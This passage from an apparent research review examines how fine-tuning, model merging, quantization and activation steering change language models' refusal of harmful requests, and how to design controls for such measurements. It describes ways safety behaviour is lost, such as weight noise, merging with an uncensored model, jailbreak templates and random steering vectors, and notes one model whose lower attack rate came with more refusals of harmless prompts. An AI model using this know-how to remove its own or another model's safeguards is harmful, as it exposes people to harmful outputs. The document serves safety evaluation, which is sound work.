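Kim and colleagues instead kept the data fixed and varied the training procedure. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is known to have had safety training, on about 14,400 Dolly examples. Their default procedure updated all the weights with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8 on each of two processors. They then varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update and so works much like a larger batch. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for more epochs to compensate.

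The best settings lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench's 520 requests from 15.96% to 4.62%, or from 83 answers to 24, as judged by a list of refusal phrases. Usefulness did not fall, as the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4o marks from 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89. For Alpaca, better settings cut the ASR from 18.46% to 8.08%, while the MT-Bench score fell slightly from 4.98 to 4.67.

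With the data held fixed, more than two thirds of the harm measured after fine-tuning on Dolly depended on the training procedure. But 24 harmful answers remained, and Qi and colleagues counted none for the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same requests. Kim and colleagues compare fine-tuned models only with one another and give no score for the parent, so readers could easily mistake the 11-point reduction for a full recovery.

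Other tests show smaller gains. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, better settings reduced the ASR only from 57.50% to 48.85%. The tuned model also succeeded on fewer of the set's harmless prompts, 74.76% instead of 80.48%, so it may be safer partly because it is more cautious. On AdvBench, better settings reduced the ASR from 63.46% to 13.27% for a Qwen model and from 49.04% to 18.27% for a Phi model. The improvement is large for every model, but Llama-2 is the most favourable case.

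The starting figures also look high. Kim and colleagues say that their defaults follow Qi and colleagues, but they report 18.46% compliance with the AdvBench requests, whereas Qi and colleagues' Alpaca-trained Llama model complied with only 5.2%, as measured by a phrase list. A different number of epochs or a different phrase list could explain the gap, but two nominally equivalent recipes still differ by 13 points, more than tuning the settings gained. If Kim and colleagues picked the winning settings by their scores on these same 520 requests, the resulting 4.62% is also somewhat optimistic. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings by accuracy on the task itself, as most users would, and measuring safety afterwards.

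Kim and colleagues also kept the training procedure but replaced Dolly with examples from ORCA, a Microsoft collection of instructions with detailed explanations. The ASR was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19%, a single answer, with 50,000. The MT-Bench scores of 4.83 and 5.04 show that the models still worked. ORCA's answers were new to the model, yet training on them did no measurable harm, so new content isn't enough by itself to cause a loss.

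However, changing the weights can be enough to remove safety behaviour, even without any training data. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the unedited model, the safety behaviour disappeared at a noise level (a standard deviation of 0.004) where usefulness was falling only slowly. Among their fine-tuned models, ASR also tended to rise with distance from the parent. The most likely explanation is that both distance and direction matter, and that ORCA's examples move the weights in a less damaging direction.

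It is unclear what makes ORCA different. Kim and colleagues measured each dataset's similarity to a published safety dataset on a scale from 0 to 1. ORCA scored highest, at 0.013, but they consider this too low to explain the result. ORCA may also differ because it contains some refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, and 50 examples would be only 0.3% of a dataset of 15,000. Filtering ORCA as Qi and colleagues filtered Dolly and Alpaca, then repeating the run, would be an easy way to test this.

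These results refute the claim Kim and colleagues set out to challenge, that fine-tuning on harmless data inevitably reduces safety. They don't refute the narrower claim that some harmless datasets reduce safety under common settings, which the Dolly and Alpaca figures support.

### Removing the most suspicious examples

If some harmless datasets reduce safety more than others, a few bad examples might be responsible. One theory is that certain innocent-looking examples push the weights in directions that undo safety training, which is called gradient conflict. Leaving those examples out should then protect the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tests this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra safety training. It ranks Alpaca examples in two ways, by how closely their gradients align with those of openly harmful examples and by another group's method for finding outliers.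 It then trains each model on either the 100 examples with the least conflict or 100 random ones.

| Parent | ASR before | 100 random examples | Least conflict, gradient ranking | Least conflict, outlier ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released Instruct model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

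The column of random examples is the control, since it uses the same training procedure and number of examples. Avoiding conflict according to the gradient ranking kept the attack success rate (ASR) 9 to 29 points lower than with random examples. Using the outlier ranking instead gave a lower ASR than random examples for two of the models, but a higher one for the third. Even in the best case the ASR rose by more than 46 points, so avoiding conflict, as these methods measure it, does not prevent the collapse in safety.

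This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' 4.62%, and a third result seems to contradict it even more directly, because it uses the same model and dataset. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* scored each example by whether its gradient points more towards a deliberately harmful version of the model than towards a safer one. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 of the lowest-risk Alpaca examples resulted in an ASR of 0.36%, compared with 65.82% for 1,000 of the highest-risk ones.

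| | Kim and colleagues | *When Safety Routing Breaks* | *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Data | About 14,400 Dolly examples | 100 least-conflict Alpaca examples | 1,000 lowest-risk Alpaca examples |
| Weights trained | All | All | LoRA, rank 8 |
| Learning rate | Tuned (default 0.00002) | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
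| Updates | Varied | 25 | 1,250 |
| Test | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | CategoricalHarmfulQA |
| Judge | Phrase list | GPT-4o mini | Llama Guard 3 |
| ASR | 4.62% | 52.7% | 0.36% |

No two columns share a test or a judge. Those differences matter, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points. The training recipes are a better explanation. Kim and colleagues give 0.00005 as an example of a learning rate so high that the model diverges early and its ASR stays high however long training continues. *When Safety Routing Breaks* uses that rate to update all the weights. This recipe is harsh enough to reduce general knowledge too. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples lowered the released model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 68.6% to 55.0%, while the LoRA recipe left it at 68.2%. The high ASR after so few updates is therefore what we would expect from Kim and colleagues' account.

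Using LoRA also makes the 0.36% ASR less surprising. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, even 100 random examples left an ASR of only 2.4% under LoRA. But LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because LoRA training on the 1,000 highest-risk examples produced an ASR of 65.82% with the same settings, test and judge as the 0.36% run.

The studies also differ in how well they rank examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* also tested closely related versions of the two older ranking methods, again on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alpaca. Training on the gradient method's top- and bottom-ranked examples gave ASRs of 33.09% and 26.73%, a small difference. The outlier method's examples gave 77.27% and 38.91%. The "least conflicting" examples in *When Safety Routing Breaks* may therefore not be the least harmful ones. The decisive experiment would be to train on the lowest-risk examples with the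 harsh recipe, and on the least-conflict examples with a gentle one. Until someone runs it, the three results are compatible: a harsh enough recipe makes most harmless data dangerous, and under a gentler one much depends on the choice of examples.

### Which claims each design supports

The claim that a dataset made a model less safe requires comparing two datasets under the same training recipe. Kim and colleagues' ORCA runs provide this comparison, so their results support attributing most of the 15.96% to Dolly's content, at their default settings. The ranked subsets show that naming the dataset isn't specific enough, since 1,000 Alpaca examples can leave a model's safety nearly intact or severely damage it, depending on which examples are chosen. The self-written answers support a weaker claim, that something about the original answers matters, and only if the starting checkpoint had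 safety to lose.

To show that a training recipe made a model less safe, a researcher has to compare two recipes on the same dataset. Kim and colleagues' tuning experiments do this. The comparison between full training and LoRA in *When Safety Routing Breaks* does too, as long as the claim is about the two complete recipes. To attribute the loss of safety to the learning rate or the adapter alone, a researcher would have to change only that factor.

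The claim that fine-tuning itself makes models less safe is ambiguous. If it means that every run does so, the ORCA result and the LoRA run that started from a parent at 6.2% and ended at 2.4% are counterexamples. If it means that fine-tuning usually does so, the quantity to estimate is an average over the datasets and recipes people actually use, which neither a before-and-after delta nor a single control edit can estimate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues come closest to estimating it, with four models, five datasets and four LoRA settings for each model-dataset pair. On the four datasets with checkable answers, only the smallest model ended less safe on average, although some of the scores are unreliable because the models had begun to answer harmful requests with a single letter or word. They also note that the vast majority of earlier studies used Alpaca, so the agreement among those studies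 is good evidence about Alpaca but much weaker evidence about the data a typical company would use.

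## Controls for merged and quantized models

Unlike fine-tuning, merging and quantization compute new weights directly from existing ones, without a training run. There is no training seed to vary, but results can still differ between runs because some merging methods discard weight changes at random and some quantization methods use sample text to choose the rounded values. The reference model is still a problem for both edits. A merge has several parents, so the delta depends on which one the tester subtracts. A quantized model has a single parent, but comparing the two can't show whether the particular rounding caused a change or any disturbance of that size would have caused it.

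### Choosing among the parents of a merge

In an invented example, a merged model is the weighted average θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where θ₁ is a cautious general chat model with an ASR of 2% and θ₂ is a medical specialist with an ASR of 30%. The merged model has an ASR of 12%.

| Reference | Its ASR | Safety delta of the merge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The general model | 2% | +10 |
| The medical specialist | 30% | −18 |
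| The average of the two | 16% | −4 |

A company that serves the general model and wants to add medical knowledge should look at the 10-point rise in ASR. A clinic that already uses the specialist would see the 18-point fall. The parents' average also corresponds to a real alternative, since a server that sent each request to either parent with equal probability would have an expected ASR of 16%. The merge's ASR is lower than that.

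That last comparison depends on λ. With λ = 0.8, the matching server would send 80% of requests to the general model, and its ASR would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6%. The same merge would be 4.4 points worse than the mixture. A merge's ASR need not equal the mixture's, or even fall between its parents' scores, because a model's answers are not a linear function of its weights.

Many merges have more than two parents. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write the general case as

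θ_merge = θ_start + Σ λᵢ f(τᵢ), with τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_start

Here θ_start is a safety-trained chat model, θᵢ is a version of it fine-tuned for one skill, and f is the operation a particular method applies to the differences, such as trimming the small ones. The chat model is the obvious reference for the whole merge. A tester can find out what one skill contributed by repeating the merge without it and using the result as a control edit.

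### Is the base model a "safety floor"?

Some merges combine a chat model with its own pretrained base model. Instruction tuning makes models overconfident, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that moving part of the way back towards the base model reduces this overconfidence. To see how this affected safety, they merged Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own base model, at nine values of λ, the weight on the instruction-tuned parent. They measured safety with ToxiGen, a test about toxic language on which a higher score is safer, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge on which a lower score is safer.

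| Model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (λ = 0) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| λ = 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| λ = 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| λ = 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Instruction-tuned (λ = 1) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Hu and colleagues call the base model the "Safety Floor". They argue that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model, and that any merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

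Hu and colleagues' own figures contradict the second claim. All nine Qwen merges score below the base model on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges and six Qwen merges score above both parents on WMDP. In total, 24 of the 36 results are less safe than the base model's. The differences are small, at most 2.6 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. Neighbouring merges also share most of their weights, so nine results in the same direction are weaker evidence than nine independent ones. The figures don't prove that merges are more dangerous than base models, but they can't support a guarantee that merges never are.

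There was also little reason to expect a merged model to be at least as safe as its less safe parent. The same paper's main finding is that merges can outperform both parents. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, the best Gemma-3-12B merge scored 44.3%, against 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned one. If merging can improve a model's answers about chemistry in general, it can presumably improve its answers about dangerous chemistry.

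The argument from public availability doesn't rule out a merge that follows instructions like one parent and refuses as rarely as the other, which would be more useful to a malicious person than either parent. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the Gemma base model scored 19.4%, the instruction-tuned model scored 77.1%, and a merge at λ = 0.9 scored 76.2%. The sweep doesn't show whether any of these merges also refuses as rarely as the base model, because neither safety test measures refusals. WMDP tests knowledge, and ToxiGen tests whether the model recognizes hateful statements, if Hu and colleagues used the standard version in their testing software.

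A narrower version of the argument holds, because both parents are public and merging them doesn't even need a graphics processor, so publishing the merged weights adds little to what a determined person could make at home. But for a company whose customers now use the instruction-tuned model, the relevant change is the drop in ToxiGen score after moving only a tenth of the way to the base model, from 86.4 to 58.2 for Gemma and from 82.8 to 58.1 for Qwen. Linear interpolation between the parents' scores would give 82.1 and 80.6 for those merges.

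A drop this abrupt needs checking, especially since Gemma's instruction-following score hardly moved over the same step and its ToxiGen score barely changed between λ = 0.8 and 0.9. The drop may be real, or the testers may have run the instruction-tuned models differently, for instance with a chat template that they didn't use for the merges. They could settle this with little extra work by running the merging software with λ = 1, which should return the instruction-tuned model unchanged, and testing the output in the same way as the other merges.

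### Merged skills under static and adaptive tests

The benchmark that Ma and colleagues released in August 2026 measures compliance with harmful requests. They merged either a mathematics skill or an "uncensored" model (one altered to stop refusing) into each of three chat models. Using four merging methods and five values of λ, they made 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 120 merges and tested each on 400 fixed requests from HarmBench. For a selection of merges, they added an adaptive test on 50 of the requests, in which software kept revising the prompt to get past the model's refusal. They counted an answer as harmful only if two judges both labelled it harmful. On 100 answers, this rule agreed with the researchers' hand labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.66.

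On the fixed requests, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B looked about equally safe, both before merging and after gaining the mathematics skill. But the adaptive test raised the ASR by an average of 20 points for Qwen and its mathematics merges, and by only 3 for Llama and its merges. Ma and colleagues conclude that static safety does not predict robustness to attack.

This conclusion concerns the level of safety, and the deltas tell a different story. They follow from the published rates for Qwen on the 50 requests:

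| Model | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Static delta | Adaptive delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before merging | 24% | 48% | | |
| With mathematics, λ = 0.6 | 10% | 28% | −14 | −20 |
| With mathematics, λ = 1 | 12% | 36% | −12 | −12 |
| With uncensored model, λ = 0.6 | 52% | 54% | +28 | +6 |
| With uncensored model, λ = 1 | 66% | 58% | +42 | +10 |

The mathematics merges look safer than their parent on both tests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the merges' weakness under attack came from Qwen. They also attribute most of the static improvement to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so that part isn't a real gain in safety. For the uncensored merge at λ = 1, the delta is 42 points on the static test but only 10 on the adaptive one, because the unmerged model already failed the adaptive test on nearly half the requests, which left less room for a rise. With 50 requests,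 each answer is worth 2 points, and the 95% interval around the 28% runs from 17% to 42%. The individual deltas are therefore rough, but the difference between 42 and 10 is large enough to show that a delta from a static test can't replace one from an adaptive test.

The mathematics skill also serves as a control edit for the uncensored one. When each was merged into Qwen or Llama, only the uncensored model raised the static ASR, so the increase is due to that model. Mistral-7B, the third chat model, started with a static ASR of 48%, and both skills raised it to between 51% and 65%, with similar results for the two. A tester who had merged only the uncensored model into Mistral would probably have blamed it for a safety loss that a harmless skill also causes.

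### Full precision as the reference for quantization

A typical 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 64 and gives each group 16 evenly spaced values. If the weights in a group run from −0.12 to 0.18, the permitted values are 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.047 becomes 0.04. That is an error of −0.007, and no weight in the group can be off by more than half a step, or 0.01. With 8 bits, the group would have 256 permitted values and the largest error would be 17 times smaller.

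The natural reference for a quantized model is its full-precision parent, usually the 16-bit version, because quantization is meant to reproduce that model in less memory. The parent is also normally the version that the developer tested for safety.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for four quantization methods in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, with unusually thorough human checking. They started from an existing set of safety questions, had GPT-4o estimate how likely a model was to decline each one, dropped those with low estimates and reviewed the rest by hand. This left 1,067 questions. Five raters with linguistics degrees then labelled 4,268 answers from four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.623 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

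| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 90.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 4-bit (QUIK method) | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 2-bit (QUIP# method) | 78.8% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| Altered to stop refusing | 58.7% | 37.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

"Error" covers gibberish and endless repetition. This category changes the result for the 2-bit model considerably. Its share of safe answers fell by 11.8 points, but its share of unsafe answers rose by only 6.1, and most of the remainder was broken text. A study that counted everything except safe answers as a failure would have reported almost twice the loss. (How automatic judges treat broken text is a matter for the section on judge errors.)

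For the other comparisons, Kharinaev and colleagues used a language model, Gemma 2 27B, as the judge. It agreed with the raters 92% of the time. If they measured this on all four versions, calling every answer safe would already have achieved about 80%, so the figure is good but less impressive than it sounds. According to this judge, the ranking of the 4-bit methods depended on the model. The table gives the change in the share of safe answers, in points, so here a negative number means less safe:

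| 4-bit method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| QUIK | +0.2 | −8.4 |
| QUIP# | −8.6 | −5.3 |

QUIK was the safest quantization method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Using more bits did not always make Llama safer, since one 2-bit version kept more safe answers (89.0%) than the 4-bit QUIP# version (84.4%).

The language of the test also matters. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, quantizing three models with two 4-bit methods changed the number of harmful answers to 300 English instructions by between −2 and +7. On a different set of harmful requests, in Korean and Arabic, the share of safe answers fell for all six combinations of model and method, by up to 8 points in Korean and 17 in Arabic. Some of those lost safe answers may have become invalid rather than harmful, because the judge labeled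 invalid answers separately. A developer who tested only in English would still have missed the decline.

### Random noise of the same size

To attribute a change to rounding, a researcher needs a control edit as well as the full-precision parent, because other small changes to the weights might have the same effect. Kim and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2 showed that enough random noise removes safety behaviour altogether. If noise the same size as the rounding error did as much harm as the rounding, that would suggest the model's refusals are fragile in general.

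Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, compared quantizing weights to 4 bits with adding random noise to them, using two chat models. They measured ASR on HarmBench and perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Edit | Llama-3-8B perplexity | Llama-3-8B ASR | Qwen2-7B perplexity | Qwen2-7B ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 7.6 | 29.7% |
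| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 8.0 | 27.7% |
| Weaker noise | 10.4 | 14.7% | 10.0 | 31.4% |
| Stronger noise | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.1 | 24.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the Llama results as evidence that simple disturbances of every kind weaken safety training. The same results also suggest that the kind of disturbance matters, because rounding did less damage to Llama's text prediction than either level of noise, yet raised the ASR more. For Qwen, rounding and the stronger noise both lowered the ASR. But Liu and colleagues did not match the noise to the rounding error in size, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the error's pattern from that of its size. They added noise of one absolute strength to all parameters, whereas rounding errors are larger in groups whose weights are more spread out.

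Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, supplies the missing match. The rounding error of a weight matrix W is

E = (W after rounding) − W

Kaya built seven full-precision models with errors of the same size as E. Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights in three models, replaced them with random noise scaled to each row of the matrix in another three, and reversed their sign in the last, giving W − E. To check the method, Kaya also built W + E at full precision, and it closely reproduced the quantized model.

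Two of three small chat models changed their behaviour when quantized to 4 bits, in opposite directions and on different tests. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer when Kaya supplied the first few words. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama-3.2-3B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
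| Average of six random errors of the same size | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rounding error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

This is the control-edit calculation from the section on reference models. Here the procedure is a disturbance of this size, and the ingredient is this particular pattern of rounding. The pattern accounts for 5.8 of the 6.2 points for Qwen and about 9 of the 10 for Llama. The results with reversed errors agree in direction, although neither is statistically significant by itself. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) applies the same kind of control, with noise and with negated and shuffled errors, to a preference that a model learned in training.

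Six random errors is a small sample, and their effects on Llama varied widely. The shuffled versions changed compliance by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, and the noise versions by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. A study with only one random control could have concluded that random error reproduces most of the real change or that it has the opposite effect. The shuffled versions also average almost half the real change, so part of that change may come from which groups of weights have large errors rather than from the exact arrangement within each group. Kaya tested only models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The size of the Qwen effect is also uncertain, because it was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels (interval 6 to 33) but 6.2 by the automatic judge.

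The result helps explain why studies of quantization disagree. Different quantization methods introduce different errors, even at the same number of bits. AWQ reproduced Kaya's Qwen effect but not the Llama one, and a popular format called Q4_K_M reproduced neither. A safety delta for a quantized model therefore applies only to the file tested, with its particular parent model and quantization method.

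General quality is a poor guide to changes in safety. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama, the model predicted harmless text almost exactly as well as before, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found the more worrying change, a substantial drop in refusals, in ten cases where quality scores stayed acceptable. A second judge confirmed all ten.

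### Ranking fixed answers and judging free text

In some safety tests, the tester supplies several possible answers, computes the probability the model assigns to each, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. In others, the model writes freely and a judge evaluates the result. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, November 2026) used both kinds of test on quantized versions of Qwen3-4B and got different results from each.

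When the 4-bit model ranked fixed answers, its scores fell by 3.0 points on bias and 5.4 on ethics, and rose by 0.4 on truthfulness. Its scores on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning fell by 1.7 to 5.0 points, so safety seemed to suffer no more than general ability. In free text, the model went along with requests for deception 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%, and fulfilled 19.0% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, up from 14.7%, while its score for following clear instructions fell by only one point. Agnihotri and colleagues call this uneven damage "jagged robustness".

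However, their design doesn't isolate the effect of format. The ranking and free-text tests cover different subjects, and only the free-text prompts included worked examples, five in each. Isolating the effect would require asking the same questions in both formats. The samples are also small. The rise on SORRY-Bench amounts to 13 answers out of 300, and a different 4-bit version, made with AWQ, gave 11 fewer harmful answers than the parent. The 11-point rise in deception is harder to attribute to chance, but Agnihotri and colleagues warn that they ran no repeats and computed no intervals.

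The gap was wider for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Ranking scores moved by at most about 5 points, while the share of SORRY-Bench requests fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of the 4-bit model's answers were incoherent, typically loops of repeated phrases, compared with 3.1% of the parent's. At most 58% of the 4-bit model's answers can therefore have been both coherent and harmful, while for the parent that share was at least 56.7 − 3.1 = 53.6%. Coherent compliance rose by at most 4.4 points and may have fallen, so most of the apparent 21-point loss of safety came from incoherent answers that would be of little use.

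Ranking tests can also show more damage than free-text tests. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits lowered its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test scored by ranking, from 76.5% to 34.7%, but raised its attack success rate on free-text answers to harmful instructions only from 9.7% to 11.0%. The two results can differ because ranking measures which of the offered answers the model prefers, while refusing requires it to write its own answer, and quantization can damage either ability without damaging the other.

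### Flips that an average hides

Researchers first studied this problem in tests of ability. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models quantized by six methods with their 16-bit originals on seven tasks. Up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, even though accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, a difference small enough to count the models as equivalent by the usual standard.

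Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right balance, even though a disturbed answer has several ways to become wrong and only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its most probable answer and the runner-up. Wrong answers tend to have small margins, so a slight disturbance changes more of them. For the largest Llama 2 chat model and one 4-bit method, 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones changed on a four-choice test. If the model had started with 500 right answers out of 1,000, 25 of them would become wrong. Of its 500 wrong answers, 66 would change, and if a third of those landed on the right option, 22 would become right. Accuracy would fall by 0.3 points, although 47 answers had switched between right and wrong.

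The same bookkeeping works for safety. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the edited model gives a harmful answer, c the number on which only the reference model does, and N the number of prompts. Then

safety delta = (b − c) / N

share of prompts that flipped = (b + c) / N

Kaya's results for Qwen2.5-3B, on 562 prompts, show how much the delta can leave out:

| Version | Became harmful (b) | Became harmless (c) | Share flipped | Safety delta (points) |
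|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 29 | 25 | 9.6% | +0.7 |
| 4-bit | 68 | 33 | 18.0% | +6.2 |

The counts for the 8-bit version are calculated from its published rates. That version is a useful control because its rounding errors are tiny and it predicts ordinary text as well as the parent does, yet it still changed one label in ten. A small disturbance can change one early word of an answer, and on a borderline request the model may then either comply or refuse. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) studies this process at the level of single tokens, over 802 compressed or disturbed configurations. A list of prompts that a 4-bit model newly answers is therefore not evidence of lost safety until someone has also counted the prompts it newly refuses. A later section covers the paired statistics needed to test whether the difference between 68 and 33 is more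 than chance.

Flips between harmless and harmful answers can't cancel out when the parent model almost never complies. If it gives 8 harmful answers to 400 requests, at most 8 answers can flip to harmless, while 392 can flip to harmful. A disturbance with no particular direction will then tend to raise the ASR, so a rise of a few points from a very low start may come from such a disturbance alone.

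Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the safety delta even when their consequences differ. Suppose that, after quantization, a model refuses ten requests for insulting jokes that it used to answer, and answers ten requests about making explosives that it used to refuse. Its safety delta is zero, but its developer would want to know about both groups.

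## Controls for steered models

Steering replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with h + αv. The strength α can take any value, so a single vector v produces a range of edited models.

### A curve instead of a single delta

For a given vector, the safety delta depends on the strength:

safety delta(α) = ASR(α) − ASR(0)

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) measured curves of this kind by adding random vectors to chat models that never complied without steering. On a single harmful request, with 1,000 vectors, the ASR of Falcon3-7B peaked at 3% at a strength of 0.75. Llama-3.1-8B reached 18% at a strength of 2, the highest tried. Falcon's ASR falls at higher strengths because the model writes nonsense, which the judge is instructed to class as safe. Testing Falcon only at a high strength would therefore have made it look safer when its output had become incoherent.

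Different papers measure steering strength on different scales. Korznikov and colleagues scale v to length 1 and multiply it by a fraction of the average activation length at that layer, so a strength of 0.75 adds a vector three quarters as long as the average activation. Others multiply v at its original length, so a strength of 1.5 in one paper may add a shorter vector than 0.5 in another.

A developer still has to pick one steering strength to deploy. The fairest way is to choose it by the intended effect and general ability, without looking at safety, and then measure safety at that strength and at strengths on either side. For their larger experiment, Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.75 for Llama because its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by less than 1% at that strength.

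### Four controls

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The same vector at zero strength | The steering software or the test settings changed the score |
| Random directions of the same length | Any push of this size would do the same |
| The same vector with its sign reversed | Any push along this line would do the same, whichever way it points |
| A vector of the same length for an unrelated, harmless behaviour | Any learned vector would do the same |

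All four controls need to use the same layer and token positions as the vector under study. Korznikov and colleagues steer at both the prompt and answer tokens, while other researchers steer only at the last token of the prompt.

A random vector can't replace a vector learned for an unrelated behaviour as the control. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses. The cosine between them is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A learned vector follows directions the model uses, so it may disturb the model more than a random vector of the same length.

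The reversed vector allows a tester to split the delta into two parts:

directional part = [ASR(α) − ASR(−α)] / 2

symmetric part = [ASR(α) + ASR(−α)] / 2 − ASR(0)

Suppose a model has an ASR of 20% unsteered, 44% steered and 12% with the sign reversed. The directional part is 16 points and the symmetric part is 8, which add up to the delta of 24. This split works badly when the unsteered ASR is close to zero. If the three rates are 0%, 10% and 0%, half the delta looks symmetric because the ASR can't go below zero. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that the reversed version of a vector meant to improve safety is itself a hazard.

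### How much harm a random direction does

In their larger experiment, Korznikov and colleagues steered models with 1,000 random vectors and tested them on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in 10 categories. The average ASR rose from 0% to 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and to 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The main range they report is 1% to 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 94 of 100 answers it had labelled harmful, so false alarms can't explain the rise.

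Random vectors also differ a great deal from one another. For Llama, 387 of the 1,000 produced compliance with at least five requests. Suppose a developer steers the same model towards formality, at the same layer and strength, and finds 5 harmful answers out of 100. If R is the number of random vectors and k is the number that did at least as much harm, the share to look at is

(1 + k) / (1 + R) = 388 / 1,001 = 39%

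The developer has found a real loss of safety but no evidence that formality contributed to it. With 19 random vectors, this share cannot be lower than 1/20, so 19 is about the minimum for a convincing control.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into components which often match recognisable concepts. The average ASR was 4.6%, the same as for random vectors. The two averages are not a fair comparison, because the random vectors were added at the middle of the network and the features at layer 19, where Llama may be less sensitive. On the single request, with the layer and strength matched, the features gave an ASR 1 to 4 points higher. Features are probably somewhat more harmful than random directions, though one request is weak evidence.

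Some of the most harmful features represented harmless concepts such as "brand identity", and the worst produced compliance with 35 of the 100 requests. The fair comparison is with the worst of the 1,000 random vectors, not their average.

### Nine behaviours, with and without an attack

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors that people might want to use. They made vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy and openness, by averaging the difference in activations, across multiple-choice questions, between the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't. They steered six models at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave them the JailbreakBench requests, either plain or inside one of two fixed templates that discourage refusal.

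On plain requests, the ASR usually moved by less than 15 points. Under the templates, rises of more than 30 points were frequent for certain behaviours, and the extremes were a rise of 57 and a fall of 50. Averages over all behaviours and strengths are much smaller. The table gives the average size of the shift in points, ignoring its direction:

| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template |
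|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
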